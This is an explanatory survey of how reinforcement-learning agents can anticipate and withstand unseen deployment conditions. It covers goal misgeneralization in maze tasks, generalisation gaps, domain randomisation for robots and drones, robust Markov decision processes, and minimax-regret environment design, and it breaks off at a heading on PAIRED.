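# Agents that anticipate unseen deployment conditions and stay robust to them

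## What is the goal, and why do ordinary agents fall short of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents trained this way race drones at champion level and play many video games very well. But an agent usually learns in one set of conditions, often a simulator, and then works in another. For example, real friction differs from simulated friction, a city may resurface its roads, or a shop may change its website. Agents that excelled in training often do badly after such a change, sometimes even one that a person would hardly notice.

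Engineers mostly respond by guessing at the changes and training for them. A more ambitious aim is a general-purpose agent that itself works out which new conditions it may plausibly meet, and behaves well in them.

### Mice, mazes and levels

A toy problem in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze can introduce the vocabulary. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and other researchers have since reused it. The mouse is the agent. At each step it sees the maze and moves to a neighbouring square, and it gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation, and training changes that rule. One run through a maze is an episode.

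The return is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Regret is the best return achievable in a maze minus the return the policy gets there. Suppose cheese gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.99 for each step the mouse takes to reach it. Reaching the cheese in ten steps then gives a return of 0.904, and reaching it in twenty gives 0.818. If the shortest route is ten steps, a mouse that takes twenty has a regret of 0.086. Regret is useful because a low return can result from either a poor policy or a maze where no policy could do better. A mouse walled off from its cheese gets a return of zero whatever its policy, so its regret is also zero.

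To talk about new conditions one needs a model with more than one maze in it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an "underspecified" Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process fixes the states, the actions and the probabilities of what follows each action, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The underspecified version leaves some parameters free. One concrete setting of all of them, such as one maze layout with the cheese in one place, is a level, written θ. The set of all levels is the level space, Θ. A policy π therefore has a separate return V(π; θ) in every level, and a separate regret:

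G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The training distribution describes how often each level comes up in training, and the deployment distribution describes how often it comes up in use. Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training distribution, but the user cares about the average (or perhaps worst-case) return in deployment, which a different policy may maximize.

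Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "contextual Markov decision process" for much the same structure. A "context" stays fixed during an episode, changes between episodes, and determines the level. The agent often cannot see the context. The mouse may see the whole maze, but a robot does not see the floor's friction coefficient. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds this into the objective for a generalist agent, which is to find a single policy that earns the highest expected reward across many environments and tasks. The agent is told its task but may have to infer which environment it is in from what it observes.

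Kirk and colleagues focus on zero-shot tests, in which the policy faces new levels without further training, but they warn that "generalisation" still covers a class of problems. The new levels may come from the training distribution, like fresh mazes from the same generator, or they may be out-of-distribution, meaning very unlikely under the training distribution. A method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another, so saying that an agent "generalises better" isn't very informative without specifying which kind.

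### Four abilities

An agent that fully achieved this goal would have to propose situations it has not encountered, judge which are plausible, prepare for those, and notice when it is in a situation that none of its proposals fits.

A mouse that has only ever found cheese in the top-left corner can propose that cheese might be elsewhere. But it might also propose impossible places, such as inside a solid wall, so it needs a way to judge its proposals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studied agents that plan by generating states to aim for, and found that most of them accept whatever they generate, including impossible states. Adding a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets significantly improved several kinds of planner. Rejecting infeasible targets isn't enough, though, because many feasible situations are too implausible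 to be worth a robot's time to prepare for.

Most robustness research addresses preparation, which means changing the policy so that it earns a good return in the proposed levels. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) addresses noticing. It assumes that changes between training and deployment are inevitable, and proposes training agents to identify unfamiliar situations and then ask an expert for help instead of acting. It tests this in CoinRun, a simple platform game.

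Anticipating a condition and being robust to it are separate abilities. A driver can foresee ice and still skid on it, and a policy can cope with ice without foresight because somebody else put ice into the training data. It therefore matters who proposes the training conditions. The designer may write a generator that produces varied levels. An adversary, which is a second process, may search for levels where the current policy has high regret. Or the agent may propose conditions itself, using what it has learned about how the world works. The agent has anticipated something only in the last case, even if all three produce equally robust behaviour.

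Who proposes the situations, whether they are realistic, and whether an agent prepared for them is also prepared for deployment are separate questions, as a drone-racing experiment shows. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to fly tracks it had never seen. They generated the training tracks with a program that draws a smooth closed curve in space and sets gates along it, which guarantees at least one smooth path through all the gates. When they placed gates uniformly at random instead, the best score on unseen tracks (success rate divided by lap time) fell from 0.165 to 0.081. The designers proposed the tracks in both versions, but many of the random tracks were infeasible or taught the policy little. The team tested whether the training carried over to deployment by flying real drones.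 The policy completed all four human-designed tracks, with lap times on average 6.6% longer than in simulation.

### What a training score leaves out

A high return in training shows that the policy works in the levels where it trained. Many policies can earn the same return in those levels and behave quite differently elsewhere, so the return can't be used to choose between them.

An early demonstration came from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018). In the video game Amidar, the player moves around a grid and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. The researchers changed only the start of the game, filling in one segment in advance. A trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level. Witty and colleagues concluded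 that the usual practice of testing an agent in its training environment measures "repetition", the weakest capability one might call generalisation. They contrast it with interpolation, which is good performance in states the agent could have reached but normally doesn't, and extrapolation, which is good performance in valid states it could never have reached in training.

Green and colleagues found the same weakness in drones eight years later. Policies trained on one track flew it very fast but completed none of the unseen tracks. The team then added a redundant gate to a familiar track, exactly on the path the drone already flew. The drone cleared the gate, lost stability and crashed. On an unfamiliar track, another policy turned right after the first gate because its training track had gone right, and it crashed too. These policies memorised a path during training, without being given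 one, because following a memorised path earns full reward on a single track.

The usual measure of the problem is the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. The standard test bed is Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with levels that a program generates from seed numbers. The agent usually trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels.

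*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) ties the gap to how much the policy's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. Its example is a grid maze where blue tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only adjacent squares. One training level has a shortcut that does not follow the tiles. If the agent can recognise that level from its opening view, it does better there by taking the shortcut than by following the tiles. But when a new level has the same opening view, the agent takes the same route and misses the goal.

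The formal version uses mutual information, I(L; π), which measures how much the policy's action probabilities tell an observer about the identity of the level. With n training levels, and expected returns that always lie between −D/2 and D/2,

generalisation gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(L; π) / n )

If the levels are equally frequent and the policy fully reveals which level it is in, the mutual information is the natural logarithm of n. For five levels, the bound is then about 0.80 D, which allows a gap that covers most of the possible range of returns. For 200 levels, it is about 0.23 D. The bound shrinks with more levels, and also when the policy treats levels alike.

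Garcin and colleagues trained a standard agent on 200 Procgen levels, then fitted a linear classifier to the features inside the agent's network. The classifier identified the current level with 49% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This does not prove that the policy acts on those features, because the measurement only sets an upper limit on the information about the level in the policy's behaviour. Still, across games and training schemes, the measured information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap.

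There is a trap in treating the gap as the target, however. Garcin and colleagues also tried a training scheme that favoured whichever levels the classifier found hardest to identify. Accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank more than under any other scheme, but the final test scores were the worst of all. An agent that has learned nothing has no gap. The bound also covers only held-out levels from the same distribution as the training levels, and it offers no protection if deployment draws on a different one. (The method that gives *DRED* its name generates extra training levels while trying to stay close to the original distribution.)

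### Why the best policy hedges

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning has a problem beyond the ordinary overfitting that better networks and more data might cure, and that this problem appears even when the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always identifies the right enclosure if the robot reads it correctly. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so map-reading is optimal there and ordinary training will settle on it. But the robot may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should have peeked, even though peeking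 was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

Everything the robot needs is on the map, so in the technical sense the task is fully observed. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how maps correspond to enclosures in general. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. Ghosh and colleagues show that it has the same effect as hiding part of the world from the agent. They start from a prior distribution over possible environments M. The training levels supply evidence 𝒟, which turns the prior into a posterior, P(M | 𝒟). Now define a new decision problem. At the start of each episode, chance draws one environment from the posterior, and the agent acts in it without learning which one it is. The true state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent sees only s. That makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and they name it the epistemic POMDP. If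 the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this constructed problem equals its expected return at test time:

J(π in the epistemic POMDP) = E[ J(π in M) | 𝒟 ]

The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a problem with hidden information, and it differs from the policies that standard training finds. It generally uses memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. A policy without memory may need to randomise its actions.

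For example, in an image-guessing game, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it. Each wrong guess loses 1 point, and the picture stays until the agent gets it right. Suppose the training evidence leaves a 64% chance that the picture shows a shirt and a 36% chance that it shows a coat. An agent with memory should guess "shirt" and, if that fails, "coat", for an average of 0.36 wrong guesses. An agent without memory should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, so "shirt" 57% of the time and "coat" 43%. Ignoring discounting, that averages 0.96 wrong guesses. A policy that always picks the likelier label is right on the first guess 64% of the time and otherwise guesses "shirt" forever. Ghosh and colleagues ran the game on a standard set of clothing images with a deep Q-network, a common learning algorithm, and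 the trained agent likewise repeated its first guess when it was wrong.

Adding random noise to every action is not a general remedy. A good maze-solver should act decisively in mazes like the ones it knows and explore where it is unsure, but uniform noise adds the same randomness in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the usual noise-adding methods can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

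Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them so that any action favoured by at least one remains an option. The combined policy strongly favours one action when the four agree and divides probability among several when they disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO, a standard algorithm, on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's test return declined during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, which did not happen with LEEP. Later work also suggests that learning to explore helps agents generalise. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), policies trained purely to explore showed a smaller generalisation gap than PPO in every Procgen game except Ninja.

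The theory seems right, but it depends heavily on the condition "if the prior is right". The prior determines which environments the agent considers and how plausible each one is. If it gives no weight to the conditions the agent will actually meet, the resulting policy hedges against the wrong things. The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers is called realisability. LEEP is even more limited, because its "possible environments" are reshuffled subsets of the training levels. It becomes cautious about new levels without generating any.

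### A general agent, or a system for one job?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a general-purpose agent. In *Towards Deployable RL*, Mannor and Tamar (2023) describe two camps. One trains agents at large scale on diverse problems and hopes that a generalist useful for real work will emerge. The other, which they join, picks a concrete problem and builds a system to solve it.

They complained that reinforcement learning research had stopped producing anything usable. Researchers tuned methods to particular benchmarks, and success there had no clear relation to value elsewhere. Benchmarks also supply the states, actions and rewards, but in practice, working out what those should be is a large part of the job. Papers almost never reported failures, and single impressive demonstrations discouraged further work on problems that were far from solved. Their example was Procgen's Maze,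 a simple two-dimensional game that was still unsolved when they wrote. They wanted the field to take on "challenges" with measurable value outside it, and to care about testing, debugging and maintenance.

This position also has an attraction for robustness, though Mannor and Tamar do not spell it out, because a stated use limits the level space. People who know a warehouse, for example, can list most of what goes wrong in warehouses and test for it. Humans with relevant experience then propose the conditions and judge whether they are plausible, and the agent only has to be prepared for them. Mannor and Tamar argued that generalist agents were an early-stage prospect and that there were nearer benefits to pursue, not that such agents were impossible.

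The generalist camp can reply that no list of anticipated conditions is complete. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make this argument most carefully in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. An agent that shops on the web can be given more recorded attempts at the same purchases, more kinds of purchase in the same shop, or different shops where the commands, page layouts and consequences of a click all differ. Only the different shops change the rules of interaction, and Zhang and colleagues hold that no amount of the other two can substitute for that. When the rules vary enough, no single fixed strategy works, so the agent has to learn to discover the rules as it goes. Ghosh and colleagues started from a different point and derived something similar, a policy that treats its own experience as evidence about which environment it is in. Zhang and colleagues' paper is a position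 paper, and its argument still needs to be tested in experiments.

Experiments from earlier in the same year support this diagnosis more strongly than the proposed remedy. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in one of five text environments, then tested them in the other four. Scores rose by between 15 and 79 points in the training environment, but by an average of only a little over 3 points in the others, where some scores fell. A model trained in BabyAI, a grid world, dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 on a web-shopping task. Training on several environments gave better results overall, with little forgetting of earlier ones. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

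The drone results address a different worry, that general policies perform worse than specialized ones. The generalist policy of Green and colleagues completed 69.8% of unseen tracks, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method. On the human-designed tracks, it was 14.5% slower than specialists that had each trained on a single track. But with further training on one track, the generalist matched or beat the specialist's lap times, in under a quarter of the iterations a specialist needs from scratch.

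Both camps could cite this result as support. Drone racing is one concrete problem with a clear measure of success, as Mannor and Tamar wanted, and variety in training solved it. That variety came from a generator that people wrote for the kind of tracks they had in mind. It is still unknown how the policy copes with moving gates, new obstacles or tracks outside that family, and Green and colleagues want a provably safe fallback controller before anyone relies on such a policy in safety-critical settings.

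## What does training on randomised or worst-case conditions achieve?

The simplest way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar conditions is to list them and train on them. The designer does all the anticipating before training starts, and must also decide how to weigh the conditions. Most roboticists train the agent to perform well on average across the list. The alternative is to train it to protect itself against the worst condition, which is the classic problem in the theory of robust decisions.

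### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training on levels that a program draws at random from a fixed distribution. For a walking robot, the designer starts with a simulator, lists the quantities that may differ in reality, and gives each one a range. The program draws values from these ranges, and the robot has to walk in the resulting simulation. *LocoWM* (2026), a typical case, trains a robot whose body weighs from 1 kg less to 2 kg more than its nominal mass, whose motors respond with a delay of up to 15 milliseconds, and whose feet have a static friction between 0.5 and 1.0. The learning algorithm doesn't change, and still maximises average return over the training distribution.

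A robot trained on randomised friction levels has to find a gait that works tolerably across the range, rather than only at a friction of 0.8. If the real floor behaves like some level in that range, it is effectively another sample from the training conditions.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace visual randomisation to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for grasping. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and a real robot pushed objects without further training. Faster simulators then shortened training. By 2022, Rudin and colleagues could train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on rough terrain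 in about twenty, by simulating thousands of copies at once.

*AffordSim* (2026) measured how randomising object positions in simulation affected a real robot's success at picking up a banana and putting it on a plate. The best of its five models was π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It was trained on simulated demonstrations and then made ten real attempts per setting. It succeeded once when the simulated objects' positions were fixed, and three times when they varied within a 10 cm window, with the same number of demonstrations. Windows of 15, 20 and 30 cm gave four, five and four successes.

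The real objects stayed within a 10 cm window throughout, so training on more variety than deployment contains may have helped. But the number of demonstrations also rose, from 300 to 2,700, and a difference of one success in ten attempts is small. The models also learned by copying demonstrations, not by trial and error. The clearest result is that varying object position mattered more than using realistic backgrounds. Without variation in position, π0.5's success rate fell from 50% to 10%, while replacing realistic backgrounds with generic textures lowered it by only 10 points. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly found that varying camera position and table height helped more than varying lighting, backgrounds or clutter, and that varying everything together worked best.

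Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomisation wasn't enough to get a real four-legged robot walking, and they first had to improve the simulated motors. Cloth is even harder, and a policy that Matas and colleagues trained in randomised simulation succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real cloth task but only about 40% on diagonal folding. The researchers He and Xu think that stronger randomisation does the least to close this kind of gap, though they caution that the cloth experiments differ too much to rank the methods.

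Many claims have been made, but the evidence for them is rather weak. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning, which cover much more than randomisation. Only 15 came with a measure of how much results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any. Theory doesn't make up for this weakness because, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality under domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, whereas robot motors usually take continuous commands.

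### How wide should the ranges be?

*LocoWM* randomises static friction between 0.5 and 1.0. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk on several kinds of terrain, uses a range of 0.1 to 3.0, almost six times as wide. The robots and tasks differ, so both choices may be sensible. But He and Xu describe such ranges as largely empirical, meaning that engineers mostly find them by trial and error.

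Training on too narrow a range of conditions leaves a robot unprepared, but with too wide a range it may learn a gait that copes with both ice and rubber and is mediocre on an ordinary floor. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic movements, randomised friction, mass and sudden pushes "carefully", because too much variability made policies overly conservative or aggressive. Wide ranges can also stop a policy from learning at all. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large variations make training diverge, so it starts widening its ranges only once the policy succeeds often enough.

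OpenAI popularised this kind of automatic widening in 2019 with a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. *LUCID* (2026) uses a recent version in which each simulated copy of the robot has a difficulty from 0 to 10 that goes up after a success and down after a failure. Each adjustable range moves from its starting setting to its final one in proportion to the average difficulty across all the copies, so an average of 4 puts it 40% of the way.

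The ranges grow as fast as the policy can learn, but the designer still chooses which quantities vary and how far. *HORIZON* (2026) deliberately pushes the limits beyond realistic operation. It sorts the physical variations into seven groups, such as contact conditions and body inertia, and can widen one group at a time so that engineers can tell which one caused a failure. A robot that copes with these extremes presumably has some margin under realistic conditions. But its test score doesn't show which real conditions it will meet, or whether they will fall into any of the seven groups.

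*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this approach beyond robots, to language-model agents that use software tools. It replaces noisy sensors with noisy text, motor faults with temporary server errors, and clutter with irrelevant tools, but people still wrote the list of problems.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

Suppose that a warehouse robot may face a dry floor, a wet floor or a power cut, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its designer can choose between three policies with these returns:

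| Policy | Dry | Wet | Power cut | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 0 | 91.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 5 | 78.35 | 5 | 20 |
| Staying put | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The fast policy has the highest expected return. Staying put has the best worst case, with a guaranteed return of 10. The careful policy is best by minimax regret, because its return is never more than 20 below that of the best policy for the conditions. The fast policy falls 50 short of the best policy on a wet floor, and staying put falls 90 short on a dry one.

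Domain randomisation maximises expected return over the training distribution, which the designer may have chosen for convenience. If the program draws the three conditions equally often, the careful policy averages 51.7 and the fast one 40, so the designer ends up with a more cautious robot, perhaps without intending to.

Rigter (2023) explains in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the worst-case criterion ignores how likely each condition is, so it may sacrifice performance in nearly all conditions for the sake of a very unlikely one. That happens here, where staying put scores 5 more than the careful policy during a power cut but 70 less on a dry floor.

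Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a compromise between the expected return and the worst case. With α = 0.10, the worst tenth consists of the power cut and the wet floor, so the fast policy scores (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 20) / 0.10 = 18. The careful policy scores 63.5 and staying put scores 10. With α = 1 the measure is the expected return, and with α = 0.01 it counts only the power cut, as the worst-case criterion does. The careful policy scores highest for any α between about 0.011 and 0.33, so the designer doesn't need to choose α precisely but does need to know the probabilities at least roughly. EPOpt, a 2017 method that He and Xu discuss, applies this measure to a collection of simulators. It trains on the simulated worlds where the policy does worst and adjusts the collection as real data arrive.

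The usual robust objective takes the worst case over models of the environment but averages over chance events within each model, so it guards against epistemic uncertainty and is neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter considers this natural when a policy runs many times and luck evens out. It is less suitable when even one accident is unacceptable. For such cases, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest cost along a run instead of the total, and requires the policy to stay within that limit under the worst model in the set.

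### Robust decision processes

The warehouse table involves a single choice. In a longer task the robot chooses again at every step, and the standard tool is a robust Markov decision process. Instead of one fixed model, it has an uncertainty set, 𝒫, containing all the models of the environment that the designer considers plausible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the model:

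maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of V(π; P)

The set is often a ball around a best estimate. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which starts from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and allows any probabilities within a distance σ of the nominal ones. With total variation as the distance, σ = 0.1 lets the adversary move up to 10% of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

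Ordinary algorithms work out the value V(s) of each state as the reward now plus the discounted average value of what comes next. The robust version, the worst-case Bellman update, replaces that average with the lowest average that the set permits:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed probabilities for the next state s′. The algorithm starts with any guess at each state's value and updates them all repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge.

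The simplest example is the contamination set, one of three analysed in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025). The nominal model holds with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, the adversary can send the agent to any state, so it chooses the worst one in the whole problem. If the next state is worth 80 on average under the nominal model, the worst state is worth 0 and δ is 0.05, the update uses 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76.

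The update handles one state at a time, so it requires that the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state without affecting its options in any other. A set of probabilities with this property is called rectangular. The adversary then faces an ordinary decision problem, in which it picks probabilities instead of actions, and the standard algorithms solve it.

But in practice, one unknown quantity often affects many states. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and the floor has an unknown slipperiness p between 0 and 1. In room A the robot walks and earns 1 − p. In room B it can wait, which earns 0, or slide a crate, which earns 2p − 1 because crates slide better on slippery floors. If both rooms have the same floor, the robot should slide the crate half the time when it is in room B. Its expected return is then 0.25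 for every p, because a change in p affects the two rooms' earnings equally and in opposite directions. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately for each room, making room A slippery and room B sticky. The best guaranteed return is then 0, and the robot should never slide the crate.

The shared floor gives a better guarantee but is harder to compute with. The adversary can no longer choose for each state separately, because a choice that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even scoring a fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows that a fast method could also determine whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, a famously hard problem.

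Designers therefore tend to use rectangular sets and accept the caution that comes with them. This caution comes partly from impossible combinations, like the two floors above, and partly from accumulation over time. A designer who sets δ to 0.05 to cover one rare accident allows a 5% chance of one at every step, so the chance of at least one over 20 steps is 64%. A milder kind of rectangular set links the actions within a state but not the states themselves. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that this reduces the caution and typically improves performance, although the best policy may then have to randomise.

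### Policies that find out where they are

Memory can also reduce the return an agent gives up by being cautious. In another example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time. With a reward available every second step and a discount factor of 0.9, that guarantees an expected return of 2.37. A policy with memory tosses a coin once and uses the result to choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. An agent that knew the right door from the start would get 4.74.

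Suppose we add a third possible world, in which each door gives a reward at random half the time. There is nothing to learn in that world, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The two policies are then equally good by the worst-case criterion, even though the one with memory is far better in both of the original worlds. A designer who adds such a world as a precaution may therefore remove the reason to learn.

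Robots already benefit from memory. A four-legged robot from 2021, described by He and Xu, estimated the properties of its surroundings from its recent movements and adapted within a fraction of a second. A humanoid from 2024 walked outdoors after training only in randomised simulation, using its history of observations and actions to handle disturbances. These results fit Ghosh and colleagues' theory, but the robots learned which clues to look for by training in environments that the designers had supplied.

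### Training against a disturbance

Computing an exact worst case is impractical for most robots, but training can approximate it. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, trains a second policy, the adversary, to apply destabilising forces to the robot while the robot learns its task. As the robot learns to withstand one kind of push, the adversary is trained to find another, so the robot meets difficult cases much more often than it would with random pushes.

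The adversary can choose only among disturbance forces that the designer allows, and unlike adversaries that build whole levels, it can't change the layout of the environment. A robot trained this way may withstand well-timed shoves and still be unprepared for wet floors. He and Xu treat both this method and EPOpt as domain randomisation that optimises for the worst part of the distribution instead of the average. They think this helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

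Rigter applies worst-case training to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. An agent that trains in a simulator learned from such data tends to exploit the simulator's errors where the data are sparse. Rigter's method, RAMBO, trains the simulator as an adversary to the agent, so that it makes pessimistic predictions about actions the data don't cover.

### Can data choose the set?

All these guarantees cover only the conditions the designer listed, and changing that list can change which policy is chosen, even when the robot and the warehouse stay the same. If the designer leaves out the power cut, the policy with the best worst case changes from staying put to the careful policy, which guarantees a return of 70. The minimax regret choice can change too. If the designer adds an empty warehouse at night, where the fast policy returns 200, the careful one 90 and staying put 10, the careful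 policy has a regret of 110 there. The fast policy then has the smallest maximum regret, at 50. None of these numbers apply if somebody leaves a cable across the floor, because the designer didn't list that condition.

The natural reply is to let data set the boundaries. Grand-Clément gives a precise version. If random observations of a fixed true environment determine the set, then

P( actual return ≥ guaranteed return ) ≥ P( true environment is in the set )

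A set that contains the true conditions 95% of the time therefore gives a guarantee that holds at least 95% of the time. This is a good answer to the objection that the set's size is arbitrary, at least when the designer can collect data from the environment where the agent will work.

However, fitted sets bring back the computational problem. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that a joint confidence region around a model fitted to data is inherently non-rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, without extra assumptions about rewards, state-by-state updates work only for rectangular sets. With an extra assumption, they also work for several other sets, but all of those are equivalent to rectangular ones.

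One way around this is to give up state-by-state updates. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) adjusts the policy directly and includes a scheme that guarantees global optimality. It also gives an efficient way to approximate a policy's score, with an error that grows as the set becomes less rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single overall limit on deviation, so the adversary can't make every state as bad as possible at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) keeps a rectangular structure but builds the set from mixtures of models that the algorithm can only sample. Each halving of the permitted error takes roughly four times as many samples.

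*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of data needed also depends on the shape of the set. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, finding a near-optimal robust policy takes about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary problem if the set is defined by total variation, but at least about ten times as many as the ordinary problem if it is defined by chi-square divergence. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. A radius of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing under the two measures, but the choice between them clearly matters. A guarantee that needs few samples also doesn't imply that the set resembles deployment.

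Roboticists have a more practical version of the same reply. SimOpt (2019) adjusts the randomisation until simulated runs match real ones, and BayRn (2021) tunes it according to the return on the real robot. Both base the ranges on evidence, but they need access to the real system first, and what they learn describes the system as it was during those runs. Grand-Clément's inequality has a similar limit, because it assumes that the policy will run in the same environment that produced the data. Infra-Bayesian agents, which also plan for the worst case over a set, are meant to cope when no complete model on the list is right. For the methods here, warehouse records can show how slippery the wet floors get, but if the power has never failed, someone still has to think of including a power cut.

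## Can an adversary find the situations a designer did not think of?

A designer can specify what may vary, such as where the blocks in a maze stand, and let an automatic process choose the settings. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach, called unsupervised environment design, because listing every edge case may be impossible. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot picks objects out of a bin. The developer may not know how the objects usually pile up, but can easily write a simulator in which each object has a position. The automatic process, called the level chooser, then sets the positions to suit the robot's current policy.

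### The regret game

Dennis and colleagues treat training as a game. One player is the policy π and the other is the level chooser, which picks a level θ from the level space Θ. The chooser's score is the policy's regret in that level, and the policy's aim is to keep the score down:

min over π: max over θ in Θ of G(π; θ)

The levels a chooser builds depend on how it is scored. A chooser rewarded for the policy's low returns will wall off the cheese. A chooser that places blocks at random will produce scattered obstacles and rarely a maze. If the score is regret, a level with the cheese walled off scores zero, and so does a level the policy has mastered, so the chooser scores only where the policy fails and another could succeed. Dennis and colleagues point out that these choosers correspond to three old rules for deciding under ignorance. Random placement follows Laplace's rule of treating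 all possibilities as equally likely, low returns follow Wald's worst-case rule, and regret follows Savage's rule.

The guarantee holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The policy is then a minimax regret policy, meaning its worst-case regret is the smallest achievable. If that value is 0.2, the policy's regret is at most 0.2 in every level of the level space, including levels it never trained on.

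A second theorem gives conditions under which minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable level. Suppose that failure always returns 0, success returns between 0.6 and 1, and at least one policy succeeds in every solvable level. That policy's regret is never more than 0.4, while a policy that fails in any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.6 there. The theorem holds only if the gap between failure and success is wider than the spread of returns within each. The usual maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because the return for success falls from 1 to 0.1 as the agent takes longer, which leaves a spread of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1. So the theorem, as stated, doesn't cover the mazes that most of this research relies on.

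Two further difficulties are that training may never reach an equilibrium and that nobody can calculate regret without knowing the best achievable return in each level. The main algorithms differ mostly in how they deal with the second problem.

### PAIRED: a second agent

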